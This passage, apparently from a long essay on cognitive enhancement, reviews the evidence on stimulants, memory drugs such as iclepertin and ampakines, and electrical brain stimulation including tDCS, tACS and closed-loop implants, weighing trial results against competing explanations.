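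For healthy adults, this evidence is limited. A sample of five adults can be enough to show that a drug changes brain connectivity in the same direction as in children, but not to measure how well it helps adults think, and Kay and colleagues report no test scores for them. The finding that well-rested children without ADHD gained nothing is also uncertain, because the estimated effect of stimulants on the main set of cognitive tests had a standard error of 3 points, on a scale with a standard deviation of 10. The study could not have distinguished an SMD of 0.2, or a gain of 2 points, from zero.

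The null result for attention networks also has limits. Kay and colleagues had a 95% chance of detecting effects of between 0.13 and 0.17 standard deviations in these networks, so their result is good evidence against the effects of around 0.89 that an earlier study had reported. But most of the effects they found elsewhere were below 0.17, so they could have missed a slightly weaker effect on attention networks. Resting scans also don't show everything a drug does when someone is concentrating. The researchers found no significant effect of stimulants on brain activity evoked by a working memory task, but only 109 of the children in that analysis had taken one.

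If Kay and colleagues are right, doctors prescribed stimulants for decades with a partly wrong idea of how they help. Both sides agree that the drugs raise dopamine and noradrenaline. It is still unclear how this affects the brain's networks and behaviour, which someone would need to know to design a better drug. This fits the complexity view, but it also shows that people need little understanding of a drug to use it once they have found it.

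### Effort, wakefulness and ability

A stimulant could raise someone's test score by waking them up, making them try harder, or improving what they can do when they are already awake and trying. Only the last would be a gain in ability. Ordinary trials rarely separate these effects because all three raise the score.

The evidence that stimulants help healthy people is strongest for wakefulness. *Sleep deprivation*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 400 mg of modafinil largely offset the decline in working memory after 36 hours without sleep. It also warns that repeated doses may fail to prevent the decline during longer periods without sleep, and may leave people overconfident. These benefits matter to a pilot or surgeon on a night shift, but they mostly restore normal performance rather than improve on it.

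There is also good evidence that stimulants increase effort. The knapsack volunteers spent longer and made more moves. According to *The Dark Side of “Smart Drugs”*, Nora Volkow and her colleagues found that methylphenidate made people rate monotonous work, such as maths exercises, as more interesting. Ilieva and colleagues suggested in 2015 that healthy users may want stimulants more for energy and motivation than for cognition. Someone who studies for four hours instead of three will probably learn more, even if each hour is no more productive. If they were already rested, their higher performance counts as enhancement. But the benefit is limited, because a person already working hard has little extra effort to give, and more effort doesn't help someone using the wrong method.

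The evidence that stimulants improve ability itself, rather than alertness or motivation, is the weakest. Methylphenidate's two largest effects are on sustained attention and recall. Sustained attention is close to a measure of alertness, so recall is a better candidate for a change in ability. Repantis and colleagues' volunteers remembered more words a day later, when the drug had worn off, so it must have affected how they learned or stored the words. It may have strengthened the memories directly or kept the men alert while they studied, since they also felt less tired. Researchers could test whether motivation explains the effect by paying some volunteers well for each word they remember. If the drug helped only the unpaid volunteers, that would suggest it had worked mainly through motivation.

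People are bad at judging which kind of help they are getting. Kay and colleagues cite research in which high performers did no better on stimulants but believed that they had. This belief may be one reason the drugs remain popular. *Beyond attention* cites a global survey in which the share of respondents who had used such drugs for enhancement in the past year rose from 5% in 2015 to 14% in the latest edition.

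Stimulants may be easy to find because the brain already has chemical systems for raising and lowering alertness and effort, which let animals rest at some times and exert themselves at others. A drug can push these systems upwards even if nobody understands how memory or reasoning works. Nobody has found a similar control for reasoning itself. The evolutionary argument suggests this is because an animal would gain little from sometimes reasoning badly, so the brain doesn't hold reasoning at a low level that a drug could raise.

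Stimulants are weak evidence for the brain analogy because people discovered them with very little knowledge of the brain. Their small effects mainly show what chance and observation can achieve. A fairer test is a drug that researchers designed from knowledge of how some part of thinking works.

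## From the molecules of memory to memory drugs

Memory provides a test of this kind, because researchers worked out much of its mechanism before they tried to improve it. By the late 1990s they could trace how experience strengthens a synapse, from the first receptor to the genes that make the change last. They used this knowledge to engineer mice with better memories, and several companies set out to develop pills that would do the same for people. The work in mice partly succeeded, but the pills have mostly failed, and the largest trials found no benefit.

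### How a synapse becomes stronger

In 1973 Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo reported the first evidence of long-term potentiation (LTP). They sent rapid bursts of electrical pulses into the hippocampus, a structure needed for forming new memories, in anaesthetised rabbits. Neurons there then responded more strongly to later signals for over six hours. Hoon (2011), in *The Effect of Manipulating the Expression of the NR2B Subunit*, describes this experiment and the mechanism that later research uncovered, which runs roughly as follows:

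1. The sending neuron releases glutamate, which attaches to two kinds of receptor on the receiving neuron. AMPA receptors open at once and raise the neuron's voltage. NMDA receptors stay shut, because a magnesium ion blocks their channel.
2. If the voltage rises far enough, it pushes the magnesium out. This usually takes several inputs at the same time, or one input firing repeatedly. An NMDA receptor therefore opens only when the sending neuron has released glutamate and the receiving neuron is already active. It also needs a second chemical, glycine.
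3. Calcium flows in through the open NMDA receptors and activates enzymes, which cause the neuron to add AMPA receptors to the synapse. The same amount of glutamate now produces a larger response.
4. This change fades within hours unless the neuron makes new proteins. For the longest-lasting LTP, signals from the synapse activate CREB, a protein that switches on the necessary genes.

There is good evidence that memory depends on these molecules. Rats and mice given a drug that blocks NMDA receptors have trouble learning where things are, and higher doses impair them more. Researchers have also added extra CREB to some neurons in the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear. When the animals learned to fear a tone, those neurons were more likely than others to become part of the memory. When the researchers later killed those neurons, the animals seemed to forget the fear.

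These experiments mostly show that memory gets worse without the molecules, which doesn't mean it would get better with more of them. To find out whether NMDA receptors limit a healthy animal's memory, researchers had to increase the receptors' activity.

### Mice with extra NR2B

NMDA receptors in the forebrain contain a part called NR2A or one called NR2B. Receptors with NR2B stay open longer, so they can detect two signals that are further apart in time. Young animals have more NR2B and adults have less. Ya-Ping Tang, Joe Tsien and their colleagues suspected that this decline makes adults worse at learning, so they engineered mice to keep making extra NR2B in the forebrain. They published the results in 1999. Flinn (2016), in *Both Genetic and Environmental Changes Can Enhance Learning and Memory*, describes how the mice did on each test:

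| Test | What the mice had to remember | Mice with extra NR2B, compared with normal mice |
|---|---|---|
| Object recognition | Which of two objects they had seen before | Equal after one day, but still remembered at three days, when normal mice had forgotten |
| Fear conditioning | A cage or a tone linked to an electric shock | Froze more after one hour, one day and ten days |
| Fear extinction | That the cage or tone no longer brought a shock | Froze more at first, but stopped sooner |
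| Water maze | Where a platform was hidden under cloudy water | Found it faster in the third and fourth sessions, before normal mice caught up |

The extra NR2B made memories last longer and sped up some learning. It didn't improve final performance in the water maze, and Hoon notes that the mice did no better on working memory tasks. None of the tests measured anything much like reasoning.

Tsien's group later made rats with extra NR2B, and their synapses strengthened much more than normal, but the effect on behaviour was limited. *Genetic Enhancement of Memory and Long-Term Potentiation but Not CA1 Long-Term Depression* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2009) reports that a burst of stimulation raised the response of synapses in brain slices to 209% of its earlier level, compared with 166% in normal rats, so the increase was about 65% larger (109 ÷ 66). The rats remembered objects better after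 one and three days, but not after an hour or a week. Their working memory was better when they had to wait three minutes between seeing the answer and using it, but not significantly better when they had to wait five.

Hoon tried to replicate the mouse results at Oxford. In a first group of animals, males with extra NR2B tended to learn the water maze faster than normal males, while females with it tended to learn more slowly than normal females. The original study had used only males. In a second group, matched for age, the gene made no difference, even though Hoon confirmed that these mice had more NR2B in the hippocampus. Other laboratories have found better memory in such mice, including on a smell test, so the effect may well be real, but it seems to depend on conditions that nobody has identified.

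One of these conditions may be how the mice live. In a second study that Flinn describes, Tang and colleagues put some mice in a large box with toys, tunnels and a wheel for three hours a day over two weeks. Normal mice that had spent time in the box did as well on the fear tests as mice with the extra gene, and their NR2B levels had risen sharply. On object recognition, they did as well as engineered mice that had stayed in standard cages. Most laboratory mice live in bare cages, so the gene may partly have made up for a dull environment, which would make some of the gain closer to repair than to enhancement.

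Some of it probably wasn't. *Differential effects of enrichment on learning and memory function*, the paper on this experiment, reports that engineered mice remembered objects for up to a week if they had also spent time in the box, compared with three days if they had not. The combination worked better than either change alone on this test, but not on the fear tests.

The extra NR2B also had a drawback. The mice had it in two forebrain areas that process pain, and Wei, Wang and colleagues (2001), in *Genetic enhancement of inflammatory pain by forebrain NR2B overexpression*, found that they responded normally to brief pain but more strongly than usual to injury and inflammation. *Plasticity of NMDA receptor NR2B subunit in memory and chronic pain* reports a similar increase in a second line of engineered mice, so the effect is unlikely to be an accident of how the first line was made.

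### More than thirty genes

NR2B is one of many genes that can affect a mouse's memory. By 2009 researchers had improved learning or memory in mice by altering any one of more than 30 genes, and most of the improved mice also had stronger LTP. *Enhancement of physiology via adaptive transcription* describes several of these changes that act on the pathway leading to CREB. Some add more of an enzyme that helps activate CREB, and another blocks calcineurin, an enzyme that normally limits LTP.

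This result is surprising if brains are too complex for partial knowledge to help. *Genes and signaling pathways involved in memory enhancement in mutant mice* says that it might seem naive to expect a change to one molecule to improve memory, but that such improvements are not rare. The review also says that most mutant mice have impaired brain function. Researchers have tested many mutants, often on several memory tests each, so some of the improvements are probably flukes. Chance alone would not explain why so many of the successful changes affect the same pathway, but researchers also studied that pathway the most.

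The list is also evidence against the simplest form of the evolutionary view, unless longer memory has a disadvantage for wild mice that laboratory tests don't show. Greater sensitivity to pain may be one. Some of the changes work by removing a brake on memory, such as calcineurin, and animals probably wouldn't have kept these brakes if they were useless. But nobody has shown what each brake is for.

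### Ampakines, PDE4 inhibitors and CREB

Tang and colleagues gave mice extra NR2B by altering them as embryos, a method that can't be used on adult humans. Drug developers looked instead for points in the pathway that a pill could reach.

Ampakines keep AMPA receptors open slightly longer, which raises the neuron's voltage and makes it easier to push the magnesium out of the NMDA receptors. The neuroscientist Gary Lynch helped invent them, and Cortex Pharmaceuticals, a company he co-founded, developed them. In 1997 researchers reported that one of them, CX516, improved memory in small experiments on healthy volunteers, both young and old. But in a trial that Donald Goff and colleagues published in 2008, 105 patients with schizophrenia took CX516 or a placebo for four weeks, and the drug didn't improve their cognition.

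In 2007 Wezenberg and colleagues reported giving a single dose of another ampakine, farampator, to 16 healthy elderly people. Their short-term memory improved, but their memory for events seemed to get worse. If that harm is real, it is the opposite of what the drug should have done, because farampator was designed to strengthen LTP, which should help memory for events most. With so few volunteers, though, either effect could be due to chance.

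PDE4 inhibitors act later in the pathway. The enzyme PDE4 breaks down cyclic AMP, a messenger chemical that helps activate CREB, so blocking PDE4 should make memories last longer. In 1998 researchers reported that rolipram, a PDE4 inhibitor first developed as an antidepressant, strengthened LTP and memory in mice. In people, rolipram causes nausea and vomiting at doses close to those that might help.

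Roflumilast, a PDE4 inhibitor prescribed for lung disease, has done somewhat better. In 2018 van Duinen and colleagues reported a trial in which healthy young adults learned lists of 30 words after taking a placebo or one of three doses. On the lowest dose they recalled two or three more words immediately after learning, without the usual side effects. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't fit the theory very well. CREB matters for memories that last a day or more, so the clearest benefit should have been in recall the next day.

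Two companies grew out of research on CREB. The biologist Tim Tully helped found Helicon Therapeutics in 1997, and Eric Kandel, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on memory in sea slugs, helped found Memory Pharmaceuticals in 1998. Part of the excitement about CREB came from a 1995 experiment by Tully and his colleagues. Fruit flies normally need ten spaced training sessions to form a long-term memory of an odour, but flies with an extra gene for an active form of CREB seemed to need only one.

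In 2004 Perazzona and colleagues reported that the inserted gene contained a mutation that would have stopped it from making the CREB protein. When they inserted a correct version, the flies' memory didn't improve. Other experiments still support a role for CREB in memory, but the most striking evidence that more of it helps was wrong. Roche bought Memory Pharmaceuticals in 2008 for about $50 million, and neither company brought a memory drug to market.

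### Iclepertin

The German drug company Boehringer Ingelheim ran the largest test of the theory in people. Many patients with schizophrenia have trouble with memory, attention and reasoning, and one explanation is that their NMDA receptors are not active enough. These receptors need glycine as well as glutamate. The company's drug iclepertin blocks the transporter that removes glycine from the synapse, which raises glycine levels and strengthens NMDA signalling (Blahova, Ikezawa and colleagues, 2024, *CONNEX, a Phase III Randomized Trial Program Assessing Efficacy and Safety*).

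Reuteman-Fowler, Blahova and colleagues (2024), in *The Phase III CONNEX programme assessing the efficacy and safety of iclepertin*, report that the drug significantly improved cognition in an early 12-week phase 2 trial of 509 patients. The trial compared four doses with a placebo, and only about 85 patients took each dose. *Efficacy and safety of iclepertin (BI 425809) with adjunctive computerized cognitive training* describes a second phase 2 trial, which combined the drug with computer training and found no difference from placebo in test scores or in patients' ability to carry out everyday tasks.

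Boehringer then ran three phase 3 trials, called CONNEX, in 41 countries. In January 2025 the company announced that the trials had failed and immediately stopped a long-term extension study, according to Fierce Biotech's *Boehringer's phase 3 schizophrenia program misses primary goal*. *Efficacy and safety of iclepertin for cognitive impairment associated with schizophrenia* (Keefe, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reported the full results in December. Across the trials, 918 patients took 10 mg of iclepertin a day and 917 took a placebo for 26 weeks, alongside their usual medication.

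The trials' main measure was a set of ten tests of speed, attention, memory, reasoning and social understanding, scored so that the general population averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10. The iclepertin group gained 0.127 points more than the placebo group, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.396 to 0.650. On an IQ-like scale, the gain is about 0.2 points and the top of the interval is about one point. The trials were therefore large enough to rule out, with reasonable confidence, an average benefit as small as the one methylphenidate gives healthy people.

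In the first of the three trials, patients improved about as much on the placebo as on iclepertin, so a smaller study without a placebo could easily have been misleading. The EU Clinical Trials Register's *A phase III randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled parallel group trial* (2025) lists 620 randomised patients, whose test scores started at about 29, more than two standard deviations below the general average. Scores rose by 2.28 points on iclepertin, equivalent to more than three IQ points, and by 2.22 on the placebo. Practice on the tests probably explains much of the improvement in both groups.

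*GlyT1 (SLC6A9) inhibition in neurological and psychiatric disorders*, a 2026 review, still calls iclepertin a candidate treatment and says more trials should clarify how well it works. That seems optimistic, given such a precise result with an average effect so close to zero. The drug might help some subgroup of patients whose receptors lack glycine, but the subgroup or the benefit would have to be small to fit that average.

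### Why the drugs did less than the genes

One reason is that mouse tests don't measure most of the abilities the patients needed. A mouse that sniffs a new object shows that it remembers the old one. The patients in CONNEX needed to think faster, concentrate and solve problems, and only some of their ten tests measured how well they learned new material. A drug could therefore make memories last longer without improving most of these scores. This fits the complexity view, because researchers know how a synapse strengthens but not how stronger synapses would lead to better reasoning. The animal evidence was also weaker than the excitement suggested, as the Oxford mice and the CREB flies show. Weak evidence could have caused the same disappointment in any field, so it doesn't favour any of the four views.

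Side effects limited the dose of some drugs. Rolipram blocks PDE4 throughout the body, including in the parts of the brain that trigger vomiting, so patients can't take enough of it to test whether it helps memory. This supports the view that the brain is hard to reach and edit. But side effects can't explain the failure of iclepertin, which patients tolerated well. Of those taking it, 66% reported side effects or other health problems, compared with 69% on the placebo.

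The same molecules also have many functions, and changing them for one purpose can interfere with the others. NR2B affects both memory and pain. NMDA receptors are essential for learning, but too much calcium entering through them can kill neurons. As Sahakian and colleagues note, doctors treat later stages of Alzheimer's disease with memantine, a drug that blocks these receptors. Someone who knew only the four steps of LTP would probably have predicted that memantine could only make patients worse.

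This supports the evolutionary view most, since a molecule with many functions is likely to have evolved to a level that balances them. It also gives some support to the access view, because researchers might avoid the effect on pain if they could add NR2B to the hippocampus alone. The complexity view has some support too, since nobody predicted which side effects would matter.

Access also explains why the drugs only poorly copy what worked in rodents. The engineered mice had receptors that stayed open longer, in selected parts of the brain, from early in life. Iclepertin gives adults more glycine everywhere for six months, which may do nothing if their receptors already have enough. According to Psychiatric Times (2025), the CONNEX researchers acknowledge that raising glycine may not be enough for patients in general. Wang and colleagues suggested studying dietary magnesium as another way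 to raise NR2B, because it seemed to do so in cultured neurons, but this is also much less direct than altering the gene. Partial knowledge of memory was enough to improve it in animals that researchers could edit.

Chemists and doctors found stimulants, which help a little, largely by accident. The memory drugs came from decades of careful theory, and the best-tested of them doesn't help at all. This is only weak evidence that trial and selection matter more than understanding, because it compares a few stimulants that survived with a few memory drugs that happened to reach trials, and most drugs fail whatever they are based on. If only 6.5% of drugs that enter human trials get past phase 3, the chance that ten in a row will fail is 0.935¹⁰, or about 51%. The failures so far are about what we would expect if theory were no worse than the usual ways of finding drugs, but they don't suggest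 that it is much better.

### From patients to healthy people

Almost all of the large trials enrolled patients, for the regulatory and financial reasons that have always discouraged research on enhancement. The lack of trials in healthy people means that a useful drug could have gone unnoticed, and it doesn't support any of the four explanations.

A drug can fail in patients for reasons that wouldn't stop it from helping healthy people learn. In Alzheimer's disease, neurons are dying, and strengthening the signals between the surviving neurons may not make up for the loss. Patients with schizophrenia take antipsychotic drugs, which block dopamine receptors and could mask a benefit. Their difficulties may also have begun while their brains were developing, so changing brain chemistry in adulthood may come too late.

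On the other hand, patients usually have more room to improve. If their NMDA receptors are underactive, a boost should help them more than it would help a healthy person near the top of the inverted-U curve. Iclepertin's failure therefore makes a large effect in healthy people less likely, though how much less depends on whether underactive receptors caused the patients' cognitive impairment.

Better evidence on ordinary learning comes from a treatment for anxiety. D-cycloserine, an old tuberculosis drug, attaches to the same part of the NMDA receptor as glycine. Because unlearning a fear depends on NMDA receptors, researchers predicted that the drug would make exposure therapy, in which people face what they fear until the fear fades, more effective. In 2004 Kerry Ressler and colleagues found a clear benefit in 28 people with a fear of heights. In 2017 Mataix-Cols and colleagues pooled 21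 trials with 1,047 participants and still found an advantage over a placebo, but a small one.

These people had anxiety disorders, but most could presumably learn normally. The trials measured fear rather than memory, so they don't show that the drug would help anyone study. But they do suggest that a theory about one receptor, worked out largely in rats, can correctly predict how to slightly improve a specific kind of human learning.

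## Electrical stimulation of the brain

The access view suggests that drugs have done little for healthy people because they spread through the whole brain. If so, methods that act on a chosen part of the brain should do better, and methods that reach deeper should do best. Electrical stimulation is a good test of this because researchers have tried it with everything from damp sponges on the scalp to wires in the hippocampus. Stimulation through the scalp has only a weak effect on neurons and adds little to test scores. Implanted wires affect neurons strongly, but they made memory worse in the largest comparison, and almost everyone who has had them was a patient.

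### A weak current through the scalp

The most common method is transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS). A battery-powered device passes a steady current of up to 2 milliamps between two electrodes on the head, usually for 10 to 30 minutes. *Quantitative Review Finds No Evidence of Cognitive Effects in Healthy Populations* (Horvath, Forte and Carter, 2015) describes two supposed effects. During stimulation, neurons under the anode (the positive electrode) become slightly more likely to fire, and neurons under the negative electrode slightly less likely. After more than about seven minutes, synapses may also strengthen or weaken through processes like long-term potentiation (LTP). Researchers who want to improve working memory therefore usually put the anode over the left prefrontal cortex.

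Most of the current applied to the scalp never reaches the brain. Vöröslakos, Takeuchi and colleagues (2018), in *Direct effects of transcranial electric stimulation on brain circuits*, measured electric fields in the brains of human cadavers. Skin and other soft tissue diverted about 58% of the current around the head, and the skull blocked another 16%. Only about half a milliamp of a 2-milliamp current would enter the brain.

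In rats, the same researchers found that a field of at least 1 millivolt per millimetre was needed to change how often neurons fired. They estimate that producing this field in a person would take about 6 milliamps applied to the scalp. Their cadaver measurements imply a field of about 0.3 millivolts per millimetre at 2 milliamps. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Measurements and models of electric fields in the in vivo human brain*, used 1,380 electrodes that surgeons had implanted in ten people with epilepsy, and put the strongest field anywhere in the cortex higher, at about 0.8 millivolts per millimetre. Their original figures were half as large because they had misread how the stimulator specified its current (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2018, *Correction*).

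A field of 0.8 millivolts per millimetre shifts a typical neuron's voltage by about 0.16 millivolts. A resting neuron at −70 millivolts has to rise by 15 millivolts to reach its firing threshold, so tDCS takes it about 1% of the way. The shift could still matter, because many neurons in a working brain may already be close to firing and a tiny shift lasting 20 minutes may add up. But the effect would then depend on what the brain is doing at the time.

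Stronger currents affect the brain more, but they are unpleasant. Vöröslakos and colleagues gave 19 volunteers rapid pulses that rotated between pairs of electrodes. At 4.5 milliamps and above, the pulses changed the size of the volunteers' alpha waves, a brain rhythm that is strong when the eyes are closed. In six other volunteers, 2 milliamps had no detectable effect on the rhythm. The stronger pulses also caused tingling, volunteers often reported dizziness, flickering lights and a metallic taste, and one person asked to stop.

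The electrodes are also very coarse. *TDCS over PPC or DLPFC does not improve visual working memory capacity* (Jiang, Jones and von Bastian, 2024) used electrodes of a typical size, 5 by 7 centimetres. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons spread over roughly 2,000 square centimetres, so a patch that large contains about 280 million of them, not counting those in the extra cortex hidden in the folds. These neurons belong to many different circuits, and the current cannot excite one circuit without affecting its neighbours.

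The folds are also a problem because a current's effect on a neuron depends on which way the neuron points, and neurons in a folded cortex point in many directions. According to Huang and colleagues, computer models show that stimulation inevitably excites some neurons and inhibits others, and that when two electrodes are close together, the field is strongest between them, not underneath them. Rats have a smooth cortex in which most neurons are at right angles to the skull. *Immediate neurophysiological effects of transcranial electrical stimulation*, a 2018 review, warns that because of this difference, effects in people may be unpredictable.

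The current that stays in the scalp may also have an effect. *Reinterpreting published tDCS results*, a 2023 paper, argues that some benefits researchers attribute to stimulating the cortex may come from stimulating nerves in the head and neck. If so, tDCS may work partly like a stimulant.

### Alternating, random and magnetic stimulation

Transcranial alternating current stimulation (tACS) uses similar electrodes, but the current reverses direction at a fixed rhythm. The aim is to strengthen a natural brain rhythm by applying current in time with it. It doesn't always work. *Low frequency transcranial electrical stimulation does not entrain sleep rhythms* reports that sleep rhythms did not synchronize with the current in 13 patients who had electrodes in their brains.

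In transcranial random noise stimulation (tRNS), the current fluctuates randomly, so neither electrode is consistently positive. One theory is that a little noise helps weak signals cross the firing threshold. A 2024 trial, *Differing effectiveness of transcranial random noise stimulation and transcranial direct current stimulation*, randomly assigned 120 healthy adults to a form of tRNS, tDCS or a sham, in which the device delivers no lasting current. During stimulation, the group given plain tRNS did better on a difficult working memory task.

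Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) instead uses a coil held against the head to produce brief magnetic pulses. The pulses pass through the skull almost unhindered and create a current in the cortex strong enough to make neurons fire. A single pulse over the right spot makes a person's thumb twitch.

TMS makes neurons fire, while tDCS only changes how likely they are to fire. If weak access were the main thing holding tDCS back, TMS should therefore work much better. *Efficacy of non-invasive brain stimulation on cognitive functioning in brain disorders*, a 2020 meta-analysis, found an SMD for working memory of 0.17 for both TMS (873 participants) and tDCS (939 participants). This is only a rough comparison, because the two methods were tested in different trials and the participants were patients, but TMS seems to have helped no more than tDCS.

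### The dispute over single sessions

Early experiments on tDCS were small and encouraging. Horvath and colleagues then pooled the results for every mental task that at least two research groups had studied in healthy adults using comparable methods. None of their 59 analyses of single sessions, which covered working memory, language, self-control and other abilities, showed a significant effect.

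Critics objected that the two-group rule excluded many relevant studies, and that the choice of which score to use from each study was inconsistent. The absence of any significant results is also a little odd, because 59 independent tests at the 5% level would produce about three false positives even if tDCS did nothing. But the analyses were far from independent, since many reused the same data under looser rules. Each also pooled only a few small studies, so it could easily miss a weak effect.

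Mancuso, Ilieva and colleagues (2016), in *Does Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation Improve Healthy Working Memory?*, combined the working memory tasks that met Horvath's rule with newer studies. They calculated a standardized mean difference (SMD) of 0.16, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.34. This effect is about two and a half points on an IQ-like scale, and it narrowly missed significance. Horvath had also found no significant effect, so the two papers were closer than their titles suggest.

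Mancuso and colleagues' own broader analysis was significant until they corrected it for publication bias. They found a larger effect when people practised a working memory task during stimulation. Ten years later, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory*, pooled 23 trials of this combination, comparing it with the same training plus a sham:

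| Analysis | What people received | SMD | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mancuso and colleagues | tDCS over the left prefrontal cortex | 0.17 | 0.03 to 0.30 |
| The same, corrected for publication bias | tDCS over the left prefrontal cortex | 0.12 | −0.001 to 0.25 |
| Mancuso and colleagues | tDCS with training | 0.29 | 0.06 to 0.52 |
| Wang and colleagues | tDCS with training, all tests | 0.19 | 0.06 to 0.32 |
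| The same, practised tasks only | tDCS with training | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.67 |
| The same, unpractised tasks only | tDCS with training | 0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |

The current seems to help people get better at the task they are practising, but it may do little for other tests of working memory. This contrast is uncertain because the difference between practised and unpractised tasks was not significant. Wang and colleagues also rated only one of 40 sets of results as having a low risk of bias. In healthy older adults, they estimated an effect of 0.17, which was not significant and was about half the 0.35 that *A meta-analysis of the effects of transcranial direct current stimulation* reported in 2024.

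Individual successes have also replicated poorly. One much-noticed experiment with 20 people reported that tDCS over the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, raised the number of items they could hold in mind by one standard deviation. Jiang and colleagues repeated it with 48 people, twice as many trials and a preregistered plan, and found no benefit from stimulating either the parietal or the prefrontal cortex. They had a good chance of detecting an SMD of 0.5, so they could rule out the original claim but not an effect of 0.17. To detect that reliably, they would have needed about 270 people, assuming that scores with and without stimulation correlate at 0.5.

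### Better memory at 65 and faster learning of mathematics

Two newer experiments provide better evidence for stimulation through the scalp. In 2022 Shrey Grover, Robert Reinhart and their colleagues reported testing tACS on 150 people aged 65 to 88. In the first experiment, 60 of them heard and recalled lists of 20 words during a 20-minute session each day for four days. One group received stimulation at 60 cycles a second over the prefrontal cortex, another received it at four cycles a second over the parietal cortex, and a third received sham stimulation.

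The fast prefrontal rhythm improved recall of words from the beginning of the lists, which depends more on long-term memory. The slow parietal rhythm improved recall of words from the end, which people may still hold in working memory. Both benefits were still present a month later. People who started with lower cognitive scores gained more.

The second experiment is the most persuasive. Grover and colleagues swapped the two rhythms between the two brain areas in new volunteers, and the benefits disappeared. Expectation or a tingling scalp is unlikely to produce this pattern. A third experiment, with 30 more people, found the original benefits again. But the first experiment had only 20 people per group, so the published effects may be exaggerated even if they are real, as with the small drug studies.

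As of late 2026, no other laboratory seems to have published a direct replication. The closest is *No effects of the theta-frequency transcranial electrical stimulation*, a 2024 experiment on young adults that applied slow rhythms over both the frontal and the parietal cortex and found no reliable effect on three working memory tasks. It doesn't refute the earlier result, because young people may have less to gain and the experiment included neither the fast rhythm nor four days of practice.

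The other experiment, which George Zacharopoulos, Roi Cohen Kadosh and their colleagues published in 2025, used random noise. Seventy-two young adults practised mathematics for five days while receiving tRNS over the prefrontal cortex, tRNS over the parietal cortex, or a sham. Before the training, the researchers used brain scans to measure each person's functional connectivity between these two regions. People with weak connectivity normally learned the calculations less well. Prefrontal stimulation helped them learn more, but parietal stimulation didn't.

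Nobody appears to have replicated the 2025 result either, though a 2013 study by the same laboratory, with 25 participants, also found that people learned arithmetic faster with random noise stimulation of the prefrontal cortex. The 2025 result depends on differences within a group of about 24, and such comparisons often fail to replicate. If the result is right, stimulation brings slower learners closer to the rest, which fits the inverted-U curve, and anyone using the method should first scan people to find out who would benefit.

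### Faster learning at the expense of automaticity

Stimulation can also harm one ability while it helps another. In 2013 Teresa Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh taught about 20 healthy adults made-up symbols for numbers over six days. Some people received tDCS over the parietal cortex, some received it over the prefrontal cortex, and some received sham stimulation.

The researchers measured how quickly people learned which symbol stood for the larger number. They also measured automaticity, or whether people came to read the symbols without trying. To test this, they showed two symbols of different sizes and asked which was physically larger. Someone who reads numbers automatically is slower when the physically larger symbol stands for the smaller number, just as most people hesitate over a small 9 next to a large 2.

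| Place of stimulation | Learning the symbols | Automaticity |
|---|---|---|
| Parietal cortex | Better | Worse |
| Prefrontal cortex | Worse | Better |

Hills and Hertwig's account of evolution predicts trade-offs of this kind. Researchers who measured only learning would have recommended parietal stimulation and missed the harm. But the experiment had only six or seven people per group, far too few to show that such trade-offs are common, and most stimulation studies don't look for them.

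Its results also fit poorly with later work on mathematics. In 2013 a steady current over the prefrontal cortex slowed people's learning of new numbers, while a randomly varying current over the same region helped people with arithmetic. The difference could come from the type of current, the task or chance. Someone who knew only that the prefrontal cortex is involved in learning mathematics could not have predicted which current would help.

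### Electrodes inside the brain

Surgeons sometimes put electrodes into the brains of people with severe epilepsy for a week or two to find where their seizures begin. Some of these patients volunteer for memory experiments during that time. The electrodes send current directly into the tissue around them, so it doesn't have to pass through the skull.

In 2012 Nanthia Suthana, Itzhak Fried and their colleagues had seven patients play a computer game in which they drove passengers to shops in a virtual town. While the patients learned where some of the shops were, the researchers stimulated the entorhinal area, the main gateway to the hippocampus, 50 times a second. The patients later took shorter routes to these shops than to those they had learned without stimulation. Stimulating the hippocampus itself didn't help.

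In 2016 Joshua Jacobs and colleagues reported the opposite. They tested 49 patients on remembering places and lists of words, stimulating the same areas at the same frequency. Stimulating either the entorhinal area or the hippocampus worsened memory on both kinds of task.

The larger study deserves more weight, but both results may be correct. Moving an electrode a few millimetres can change which cells it stimulates, and some of the original benefit may have come from activating the bundle of axons that leads into the hippocampus. In 2017 Ali Titiz, Suthana, Fried and colleagues aimed fine wires at these axons in the right half of the brain and stimulated them in short bursts that imitated a natural rhythm. The 13 patients became better at recognising photographs of people they had seen before. Whether direct access helped or did harm therefore depended on details that nobody had understood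 in advance. The complexity view would predict this, but it is hard to explain on a simple version of the access view.

### Stimulating when memory is about to fail

People learn better at some moments than at others, but a steady current stimulates the brain the same way throughout. Youssef Ezzyat, Michael Kahana and their colleagues found in 2017 that stimulation tended to help when the brain was in a poor state for learning and to do harm when it was in a good one. A device that could detect the poor states and stimulate only then might keep the benefit and avoid the harm.

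They built such a device, called a closed-loop system because the brain's own activity controls the stimulation. It works as follows:

1. A patient studies and recalls lists of 12 words over several sessions without stimulation, while the electrodes record brain activity.
2. A computer compares the activity during words that the patient later remembered with the activity during words they forgot.
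3. In later sessions, the computer uses this comparison to predict, for each new word, whether the patient will remember it.
4. If the prediction is poor, the device stimulates the brain for half a second.

The prediction comes from logistic regression, a standard statistical method. Let x₁, x₂ and so on be the strength of the brain's electrical activity at each frequency and each electrode. The computer calculates

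z = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

where P is the estimated probability of remembering the word. The numbers w₀, w₁ and so on are weights, which the computer fits to the patient's own recordings. If z is −0.4, P is 0.40 and the device stimulates. If z is 0.4, P is 0.60 and it does nothing.

In the 2018 report on 25 patients, stimulating the side of the temporal lobe in this way raised recall by about 15% compared with lists studied without stimulation. For someone who would otherwise remember four words out of 12, that is an extra 0.6 of a word. Stimulating other places didn't help. In 2023 Kahana and colleagues reported a similar gain of 19% in eight patients with traumatic brain injuries.

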